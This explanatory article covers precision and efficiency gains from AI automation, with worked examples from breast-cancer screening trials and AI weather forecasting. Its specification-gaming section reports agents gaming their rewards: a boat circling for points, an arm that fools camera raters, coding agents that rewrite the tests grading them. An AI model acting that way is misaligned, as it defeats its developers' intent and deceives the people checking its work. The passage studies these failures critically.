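# Precision and efficiency gains from automating tasks with AI, and the limits of optimising for a coded objective

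## What a coded objective is, and where the gains from automation come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human judgement, such as reading an X-ray, forecasting the weather or writing a program. For most current systems, developers supply examples or a way of scoring attempts instead of writing out the steps, and a training procedure adjusts the machine until its score is high. Once a task is set up this way, a machine can often do it faster than people and with fewer mistakes. But the score, which a person chose, rarely measures everything that person wanted, so a machine can score very well and still work badly for the people who rely on it.

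### Goal, objective and evaluator

The intended goal of an email service's spam filter is an inbox that holds every message its owner would want to see and no junk. No computer can measure that directly, but the service can record clicks on the "report spam" button, each of which gives it one labelled message. The developers therefore give the filter a narrower coded objective, which is to predict which messages users will report. The clicks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal because the two usually go together. The evaluator is the program that scores the filter by comparing its predictions with the clicks.

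A spam filter's coded objective can differ from what its users want. Users report newsletters that they signed up for and forgot, so a filter that predicts these reports perfectly will still block some mail that its owner asked for. Better labels fix this problem, but they don't fix a bug in the evaluator, which stops the score from measuring even the coded objective.

An evaluator can be more complex than a comparison with labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that gain high scores without doing the task, describes the main kinds used for large AI models. Some developers train a reward model to predict human ratings. Others use a second AI model as a judge, or an automatic checker, such as a set of tests that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the right answer. The survey's test for a faulty proxy is useful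 for all of these evaluators. A proxy is misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true objective, but its scores do not have to match the true objective's values.

### How a machine pursues an objective

The most familiar method is to fit a model to labelled examples. The filter is then a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that produces a probability *p* that a message is spam. A loss function turns each output into a penalty, commonly −ln *p* if the message is spam and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is not. A spam message given a probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, while one given 0.1 adds about 2.3. The training program calculates how the average penalty would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The loss function does not take into account what a message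 is about. Blocking a hospital letter therefore adds the same penalty as blocking a shop's newsletter with the same *p*, unless the developers think of hospital letters beforehand and add a heavier penalty for blocking them.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of labelled answers. The program, called an agent, receives a number after it acts, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher numbers more likely. Developers could train a spam filter this way by awarding one point for every message the user opens and deducting five for every message the user reports. The agent learns by trial and error what earns points, and it isn't limited to the methods the developers had in mind. It could score well by letting through junk with alarming subject lines, if people often open such messages and seldom report them.

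A machine can also generate many candidates and keep the best. For example, a program might write a thousand filtering rules and keep the one that scores highest on last month's mail. The top scorer may only have been lucky. If the trial used just ten messages and every rule were a coin toss, each rule would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, so on average about one in the thousand would get all ten right. Developers guard against this with a held-out check, a test on mail that wasn't used in training or selection. This exposes a lucky rule, but it won't expose a fault in the clicks if the labels on the held-out mail come from the same button.

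Optimisation pressure is how hard developers push a system towards a high score. It increases with more training, more candidates and a more capable model.

### Where the gains come from, and how to measure them

Part of the gain is speed. A filter sorts a message in a fraction of a second, and thousands of copies can run at once. The filter also sorts the same message the same way at any hour. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) already treated it as agreed that, over a limited range of operation, machines act far faster than people and are more precise in the details. A machine could therefore outdo people at a task without being more intelligent than they are.

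The other large source of gains is search, because a machine can try more options than any person has time for. The standard example is the now famous Move 37, which AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played against the champion Lee Sedol in the board game Go in 2016. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), also from DeepMind, cites it as an example of what search can produce when the objective is specified correctly. This is easy to do in Go because the rules determine who has won, and winning is all the designers wanted.

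The same features multiply mistakes. A tired clerk misfiles a few letters, while a faulty filter misfiles the same kind of letter for every customer on the same day. To judge whether a machine is better than a person, one therefore has to count its different errors separately. Suppose that a filter sorts 1,000 messages, of which 100 are spam (the counts are invented):

| | Filter blocks it | Filter lets it through | Total |
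|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wanted mail | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (90 + 882) / 1,000, or 97.2%. Precision is the share of blocked messages that really are spam, 90 / 108, or 83.3%. In everyday speech and in Wiener's article, precision has a looser meaning, closer to exactness. Sensitivity is the share of the spam that the filter catches, 90 / 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of wanted mail that it lets through, 882 / 900, or 98%. Throughput is the number of cases handled in a given time. If the filter takes two seconds for the whole batch, its throughput is 500 messages a second. A person who needs five seconds per message would take about 83 minutes to sort the same batch.

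Accuracy alone can mislead badly when one class is rare. A filter that blocks nothing would be 90% accurate on this batch, with a sensitivity of zero. Precision depends on how common spam is. If only 10 messages in 1,000 were spam, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the filter would catch 9 of them and block about 20 wanted messages, so its precision would fall to roughly 31%. The same arithmetic applies to medical screening, where most people tested are healthy.

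### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The worry that a machine might follow its instructions and defeat their purpose predates these systems. In 1949 Wiener drafted an article for the *New York Times*, which never printed it. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on past fears of technology, quotes the article's prediction that machines would do what people ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do".

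The 1960 article, which Wiener adapted from a lecture in Chicago the previous December, gave the warning its best-known form. Wiener wrote that if people start a machine so fast, and with effects so hard to reverse, that they cannot step in before it has finished, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener's example was a bottle factory whose program aims at maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory's objective leaves out sales, and the factory also produces bottles too fast for the owner to discover the problem in time to switch it off.

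Wiener's evidence that machines could outperform their makers came from checkers. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that rated positions by a weighted sum of features, such as the pieces won and lost, and adjusted the weights based on earlier games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, programs of this type could clearly beat the people who had programmed them. The programs still played the endgame poorly. Most used one strategy throughout, and a rating that worked well on a crowded board was less reliable on a nearly empty one. This is an early example of a proxy failing when the conditions that made it useful no longer held.

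Samuel replied in the same journal that September. In a passage included in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, except for occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

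Samuel was writing about where a machine's aims come from, and Wiener about whether people can foresee what those aims will lead to, so both can be right. Samuel's program contained only the rules he gave it, yet it played better than he could. The bottle factory, too, does only what its owner programmed it to do. Late in life Samuel came close to accepting Wiener's point. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears "almost paranoid" and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". But he endorsed Wiener's earlier view that the dangers of the machine are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form, and a badly chosen objective is one of those shortcomings.

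### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

Economists met a similar difficulty with people instead of machines. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and chose to target the money supply, which seemed more manageable. Each bank picked the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income in money terms, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account of the episode, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

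The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Its publisher put the paper online as *‘Improving ratings’* (2009).

Even a real correlation can break down when someone tries to exploit it. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of births that rise and fall with sales of wedding rings a year or so earlier. If a government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, couples will marry and have children without rings, and ring sales will no longer be decent evidence about births.

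In Goodhart's own cases, the relation breaks because people respond to the target, including the officials, who like to show that they have met it. Spammers respond to filters in the same way, by misspelling the words that the filters penalise. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model this situation with clean training data and people who later alter, at a known cost, the features that the predictions depend on. AI researchers now use the term "Goodhart's law" more broadly. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply it wherever people have relied on a metric so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful, which can happen even without a human opponent.

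Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated in 1995), a classic of management research on this subject, describes an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but customers who received too much mostly kept quiet, while those who received too little complained. It also tracked the share of claims that clerks paid within two days, which discouraged them from writing to ask which operation the surgeon had performed. The office rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" soon became familiar to new clerks.

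Kerr's medical example is about sensitivity and specificity, though Kerr doesn't use those terms. A doctor who sends a sick patient home risks guilt and a lawsuit, while a doctor who treats a healthy one gains a steady customer, so doctors have an incentive to catch every illness even if that means many false alarms. Kerr also reports that courts in Broward County, Florida, paid psychiatrists $325 for judging a person incapacitated and $125 for judging the person competent. In 1993, 570 of 598 completed proceedings ended in a verdict of incapacity. This does not prove that the fees influenced the psychiatrists, since families may bring such cases mainly when the incapacity is obvious.

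Two of the causes Kerr lists also apply to machines, with little change: managers' fascination with simple, countable standards, and the undue weight they give to the parts of a job that are easy to see. A coded objective has to be countable, so its designers start out with a bias towards what can be counted.

In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) disputed that this was folly. They argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a wise way to do so. This is plausible for people, because they bring their own motives to work, and Kerr too accepts that some employees care about doing a job well when nobody rewards it. But an agent that learns from scratch using only a reward has nothing else to guide it.

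### The boat race and the list of 2020

The best-known demonstration with a machine came from CoastRunners, a video game about motorboat racing. It was one of several games OpenAI was using in 2016 to train agents by reinforcement learning. Human players understand that the aim is to finish fast, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

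The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to meet them just as they reappeared. It often caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The game counted the points correctly and the training increased them, so the whole fault lay in choosing points as the objective. Anyone who checked the finishing order, which was not part of the reward, would have seen the problem.

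OpenAI suggested training the agent to imitate human players, having people judge its runs, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. The post also warned that an inferred reward could be wrong. An agent that had played many racing games in which leaving the road carries only a small penalty might treat it as trivial where it was more dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues trace the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best, unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means the agent gains points for moving to a better position and loses the same number for moving back, so a boat going in circles gains no points overall.

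By April 2020, the DeepMind group had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, which it defined as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". When an AI system earns a high reward this way, it is now usually called reward hacking. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, people watching through a camera rated an agent's attempts to grasp an object, and the agent learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to succeed. In a third, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a flaw in the simulated physics allowed. The fault lay in the objective for the Lego block,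 in the human evaluators for the grasping task, and in the environment for the walking robot. The collection is good evidence that such failures are varied, but it can't show how common they are because it leaves out systems that worked as planned.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that flipping the block and playing Move 37 come from the same ability, and that no objective test separates good surprises from bad ones. They expect specification to matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find intricate loopholes that a weak one would miss. The survey by Wang and colleagues, published six years later, includes coding agents that rewrite the tests their developers use to grade them.

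## Breast-cancer screening: software that helps radiologists read mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Many countries invite healthy women to have one every two or three years so that doctors can find cancers early, when they are easier to treat. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram because a single reader misses more tumours. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this effectively doubles the labour, even though the vast majority of images show no cancer and many regions are short of breast radiologists.

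Few uses of AI have been tested as strictly as the software that now helps radiologists read mammograms. The main evidence comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, the first randomised controlled trial of AI in breast-cancer screening.

### How the trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 172 of them declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 either to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial program. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

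The software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale designed to put about a tenth of all examinations at each level. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists had to read the images before switching these marks on, but they could see the score from the start. The researchers wanted the score to influence them. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms if they know that cancer is rare among low scores, and miss fewer tumours if they know that it is common among high scores.

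Radiologists, not the software, decided which women to recall for further tests. They took difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Their instructions were to recall any woman whose software score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, overruling the software in most of the cases it scored highest. Pathologists' reports on tissue samples then established whether the recalled women had cancer.

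### Less reading, more cancers found

The trial's final results appeared in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. Together the two papers give these figures, after 19 exclusions:

| | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
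| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the software group. This figure counts readings, not hours, but the number of meetings about difficult cases hardly changed (2,023 against 1,958), so the work did not simply move there. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 9% to 51%. The software group had only seven more false alarms. Precision, the share of recalled women who had cancer, rose from 25.5% to 30.5%.

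Other studies have found smaller increases. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, another Swedish study that replaced one of the two radiologists with AI found 4% more cancers, and a Korean study in which radiologists read alone found 14% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI may have found a larger increase than earlier studies because it used different software, or because its radiologists could see the scores and marks while reading. They may also have improved with practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that the increase among MASAI's first 80,033 women was only about 20% and was not statistically significant.

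### Interval cancers and the "12% fewer" headline

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, not the number of cancers found at screening. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. Even a perfect reader would miss some of them, because some leave no visible sign on the images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the three-dimensional screening mammograms of 46 interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had clearly missed 17% of the cancers and that 41% had left no visible sign.

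These cancers are also needed to calculate sensitivity. Screening with the software found 338 of the 420 cancers diagnosed by the end of the two years (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. This design suits software whose main attraction is that it saves work. The researchers decided beforehand that the software would pass if the data ruled out a rise of 20% or more in the rate of interval cancers. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the software passed narrowly.

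The interval does not lie entirely below 1, so the result does not establish a reduction. There were 175 interval cancers in two groups of almost equal size, with 11 more in one group than in the other. If the software made no difference, each cancer was about as likely to occur in one group as in the other, like a coin landing heads or tails. In 175 tosses, the gap between heads and tails is typically about 13 (the square root of 175), and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 11 about 41% of the time.

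The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, as an expert panel noted in July 2026 in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But the *Lancet*'s press release, which ecancer reprinted as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), said that the software reduces later diagnoses by 12%, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, went further and wrote of "significant decreases".

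The most encouraging difference was in interval cancers of the more aggressive types, which numbered 43 with the software and 59 without it. With 102 cancers in total, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 10, so the gap of 16 is only suggestive, and the paper reports it only descriptively. The firm result is that radiologists could drop nearly half of their readings without a large rise in interval cancers, which is already a substantial gain for a health service short of radiologists.

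### What counts as a success, and overdiagnosis

The software's coded objective is to recognise images labelled as cancer. Its makers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Screening, however, is meant to reduce deaths from breast cancer with little needless treatment. The labels are good by medical standards, but they show only that a cancer was present, not how it would have developed if nobody had found it.

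Overdiagnosis means detecting a cancer that grows so slowly that it would never have caused symptoms or death. After a false alarm, further tests show that the woman is healthy, but an overdiagnosed woman has cancer cells and may go through surgery and radiotherapy that cannot help her. Doctors cannot usually tell which women are overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly everyone they diagnose. Published estimates of how common overdiagnosis is range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

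Critics of screening think this harm outweighs the benefit. According to an opinion piece in the *New Statesman* (2025), screening prevents one death for every 1,000 women screened over ten years, and three women are overdiagnosed for each one who benefits. The piece suggests that AI could make matters worse. The English health service takes the opposite view and credits its screening programme with preventing about 1,300 deaths a year.

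In the software's training, and in any test that uses the same labels, detecting a harmless cancer counts as much as detecting a deadly one. It also raises the sensitivity in the table. If the software had prevented no interval cancers, and its group had had 93 like the control group, sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening.

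The same problem appears in the totals. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, yet doctors diagnosed 420 women in the software group and 355 in the control group. Most of the 65 extra cancers probably had undiagnosed counterparts in the control group. Some of those counterparts would never be detected, while others will be found at the next screening or later, which would mean the software found such cancers early, as screening is meant to do.

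In-situ cancers cause the most concern. These are abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began, and some never will. Screening found 68 in-situ cancers with the software and 45 without it. When the trial's early results showed a similar rise, commentators quoted by medwireNews (2023) asked whether it reflected overdiagnosis, and whether AI can learn to recognise which tumours can grow and spread.

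Hernström and colleagues reply with a breakdown of the in-situ cancers by grade, which describes how abnormal the cells look. Nearly all of these cancers were in the milk ducts. Each group had three low-grade cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. The software group had more high-grade cancers (32 against 20), which are likely to become invasive, and more intermediate-grade ones (29 against 20). The investigators accept that the extra intermediate-grade cancers could add to overdiagnosis, but stress that the number is small.

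This is a reasonable answer about in-situ cancers, but most of the extra cancers were invasive, with 270 in the software group against 217 in the control group. The largest increase among these was in the lowest grade, 100 against 67, and such tumours often grow slowly. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel took as a sign of real benefit, but the same would be true of harmless tumours. The software group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against 6, which is better evidence of benefit, although these numbers are small.

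The next screening round should help to show whether the software mostly finds cancers earlier or mostly finds harmless ones. If it finds them earlier, radiologists should find fewer cancers in its group next time, but there will be no such drop if the extra cancers are mostly harmless. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says the team plans to study that round and the longer-term number of advanced cancers.

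### What the trial cannot show about deaths

Sánchez notes that no analysis of MASAI measured deaths from breast cancer. Lång explained in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use interval cancers as a surrogate because mortality takes a long time to evaluate. This surrogate is sensible, since an interval cancer is one that screening failed to catch in time, but it does not measure overdiagnosis.

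The trial is too small to show whether the software saves more lives, even with longer follow-up. If screening saves one life per 1,000 women over ten years, it saves about 53 in each group. Software that made screening a tenth more effective would save about five more, too few to distinguish from chance. Many Swedish regions have also begun to use AI in screening, so women from the control group may soon be screened with it too, which would make any difference between the groups even harder to detect.

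*Challenges in the future of cancer screening* (2026) argues that a new method should replace an existing programme only when there is evidence that it is no worse at preventing cancer deaths. Applied strictly, that rule would delay any change for a decade or more, and by then the software would be obsolete. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which researchers in Norway have already compared with version 2.1. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening (44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version), perhaps partly because many of these cancers are not visible on the earlier image.

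The results may also not apply everywhere. The trial used one program and one make of mammography machine, its radiologists were mostly experienced, and it did not record ethnicity. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for the software to eliminate.

### Two earlier systems that disappointed

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an earlier kind of software, computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay extra for it, and clinics adopted it quickly. Evidence from everyday practice came later. Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study.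 At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in cancers found.

Results with newer versions were not much different. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) reported a sensitivity of 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and almost identical specificity. The software was built to mark tumours, but a mark helps only if it leads the radiologist to a better decision. The MASAI trial tested radiologists and software together, on ordinary patients, before most hospitals had bought the product.

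A model for detecting pneumonia failed in another way. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other, so a model could do well by identifying the source of an image instead of detecting disease. Zech's team measured performance as the chance that a model scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, where guessing gives 0.5. Sorting the images by hospital system alone scored 0.861.

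The pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two hospital systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third. A similar network could identify the hospital system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. The drop suggests that the pneumonia model had partly learned to recognise hospitals. Testing it on new X-rays from the original hospitals could not reveal this, because the shortcut worked there too. In MASAI, a program that relied on such a shortcut would probably have given low scores to many real tumours, which would later have appeared as interval cancers. The trial's interval-cancer results are therefore reassuring, but only for the machines and clinics in the trial.

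### The English trial

On 23 November 2026 England's National Health Service (NHS) launched a much larger trial, EDITH. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, nearly 700,000 women will take part at 30 sites over three years. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. One gets standard double reading. In another, the software sorts the images first, much as in MASAI. In the third, a specialist reads the images and the software then acts as second reader. Each centre uses one of several approved programs, chosen at random, so the results will not depend on a single product.

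EDITH's main measures are the numbers of cancers found and of women recalled. The researchers would regard finding one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a threshold based on MASAI, and would accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. A harmless cancer would count towards that gain. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who leads the trial with Fiona Gilbert, told NDTV in *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* that the team wants to avoid overdiagnosing milder disease. The researchers will record the size, type and grade of each cancer. They will also count interval cancers over three years, the normal gap between screenings in England, but will do the main analysis before that count is complete.

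## Weather forecasting: lower average error, weaker storms

Weather forecasts can be checked within a few days, whereas it takes two years or more to find out which tumours a screening programme missed. This makes it easier to measure the gains and losses from optimising an AI forecaster for a coded objective. The leading AI models now make smaller errors on average than the best physics-based models, at a fraction of the running cost. Many of them also predict storms that are too weak, partly because of the formula their developers used to measure error.

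### Smaller errors for less computing

To make a conventional forecast, a supercomputer starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 countries, runs a leading model of this kind, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). In 2025 it put a second model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into service alongside the IFS.

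AIFS learned mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979. The model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then repeats this step from its own predictions to forecast up to 15 days ahead. AIFS Single makes one forecast this way, while AIFS ENS makes an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts to give users a range of possible outcomes. Clare, Hahner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that both moved in May 2026 to a second version, which also predicts ocean waves.

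According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS makes errors 5 to 15% smaller than the physics model's for most variables, and gives up to a day of extra notice for rain and snow. When the ensemble version entered service, ECMWF (2025) reported that it ran over ten times faster than the physics-based system and used about 1,000 times less energy. Some of this saving comes from AIFS's coarser grid. Its points are about 31 km apart, against 9 km for the physics model, which has about twelve times as many. AIFS also needs the physics-based system to supply its starting conditions, so it cannot yet replace that system entirely.

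AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones, known as hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific, much better than the physics model does. But ECMWF found that AIFS generally makes larger errors in their intensity, because it tends to predict storms that are too weak.

### Why squared error favours weak storms

Developers trained AIFS Single and most other early AI weather models to minimise mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between forecast and actual values across all grid points. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows why this produces smooth maps with weak storms.

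Take the wind speed at one place, expressed as a departure from its average and scaled so that its variance is 1. The forecast has a spread *s* (its standard deviation) and a correlation *r* with what actually happens. Its expected squared error is

*s*² + 1 − 2*sr*

The first term comes from the variation in the forecast and the second from the variation in the weather. The third reduces the error when the two vary together. The derivative with respect to *s* is 2*s* − 2*r*, which is zero when *s* = *r*, so the error is smallest when the spread equals the correlation. Unless the forecast is perfect, it should therefore vary less than the weather to minimise the error.

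Suppose that *r* is 0.6. A forecast with realistic spread (*s* = 1) has an expected error of 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.80. Shrinking its every departure from the average by 40% (*s* = 0.6) adds no information, but the expected error becomes 0.36 + 1 − 0.72 = 0.64, which is a fifth lower. If *r* is below 0.5, a forecast with realistic spread has a larger expected error than one that predicts the average every day, which has an error of 1.

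The shrinking affects extremes most. If the wind follows a bell curve, about one reading in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average. The shrunken forecast predicts a wind that strong only about once in 2,300 readings.

Meteorologists knew a version of this problem as the "double penalty" long before AI. Suppose a storm will add 10 units to the wind in one of two neighbouring grid cells, with equal chances for each (the numbers are invented). A forecaster who picks one cell is right half the time. The other half, the squared error is 100 in the cell where the storm was missed and 100 in the cell where it was wrongly predicted, so the total averages 100 across the two outcomes. Predicting no storm also gives an error of 100. Adding 5 units to both cells gives the lowest average error, because the total is always 25 + 25 = 50. Yet this forecast is always wrong, since it shows two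 half-strength storms instead of one full-strength storm.

This also explains how a model can improve its cyclone tracks while weakening the cyclones. Subich and colleagues split weather maps into patterns of different sizes and found that the formula applies to each size separately. The currents that steer a cyclone are thousands of kilometres wide and fairly predictable, so the model keeps them at nearly full strength. The cyclone itself is much smaller and harder to predict, so the model weakens it. When the researchers followed one model through training, the strength of patterns about 400 km across closely tracked how well the model could predict them, as the formula implies.

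Squared error is still a useful measure for someone who wants a single best guess of tomorrow's temperature, because it rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. But anyone deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs to know how strong the storm could get.

### Two ways to change the objective

Subich and colleagues kept the single forecast and changed the loss function. For patterns of a given size, let *a* be their strength in the forecast, *b* their strength in the real weather and *r* the correlation between the two. The squared error is *a*² + *b*² − 2*abr*, which can be rearranged as

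(*a* − *b*)² + 2*ab*(1 − *r*)

The first part is a penalty for the wrong strength, and the second is a penalty for patterns that don't match. The trouble is that *a* also appears in the second part, so a model can reduce that penalty just by making everything weaker. The adjusted loss puts the larger of *a*² and *b*² in place of *ab*:

(*a* − *b*)² + 2 max(*a*², *b*²)(1 − *r*)

With *b* = 1 and *r* = 0.6, the full-strength forecast still scores 0.80, but the shrunken one now scores 0.96 instead of 0.64.

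The researchers retrained GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, with this loss. Retraining took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a similar model from scratch. In forecasts of five days or longer, the effective resolution, roughly the size of the smallest patterns that a model reproduces at realistic strength, went from about 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures come from slightly different tests, because the original model loses fine detail while the retrained one eventually adds too much. In five-day forecasts of Hurricane Ian in late September 2022, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km of its actual position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's cyclones, the two versions had equal position errors, but the retrained model's storms were stronger. They were about as strong as in the training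 data, which shows cyclones as somewhat weaker than observed.

The paper also warns forecasters against chasing scores and "confusing what's easy to calculate with what's truly important".

A sharper single forecast still has to put the storm in one place. An ensemble can put it in several, but only if training rewards this. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, therefore trained the model behind AIFS ENS on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble of *M* forecasts *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and an outcome *y*, the score is

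CRPS = (1/*M*) Σⱼ |*x*ⱼ − *y*| − (1/2*M*²) Σⱼ Σₖ |*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ|

A lower score is better. The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between the forecasts themselves, so some disagreement within the ensemble can lower the score. Scattering the forecasts wildly doesn't help, because that increases the first term too.

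In the example of the two grid cells, consider the score for one cell. If every forecast adds 5 units there, the first term is always 5 and the second is zero, so the score is 5. If every forecast puts the storm in the same cell, the score is 0 or 10, again 5 on average. But if half the forecasts add 10 units and half add none, the first term is 5 and the second is 2.5, so the score is only 2.5. More generally, if the true chance of a storm in the cell is *p* and a share *q* of a large ensemble shows one, the expected score is

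10[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]

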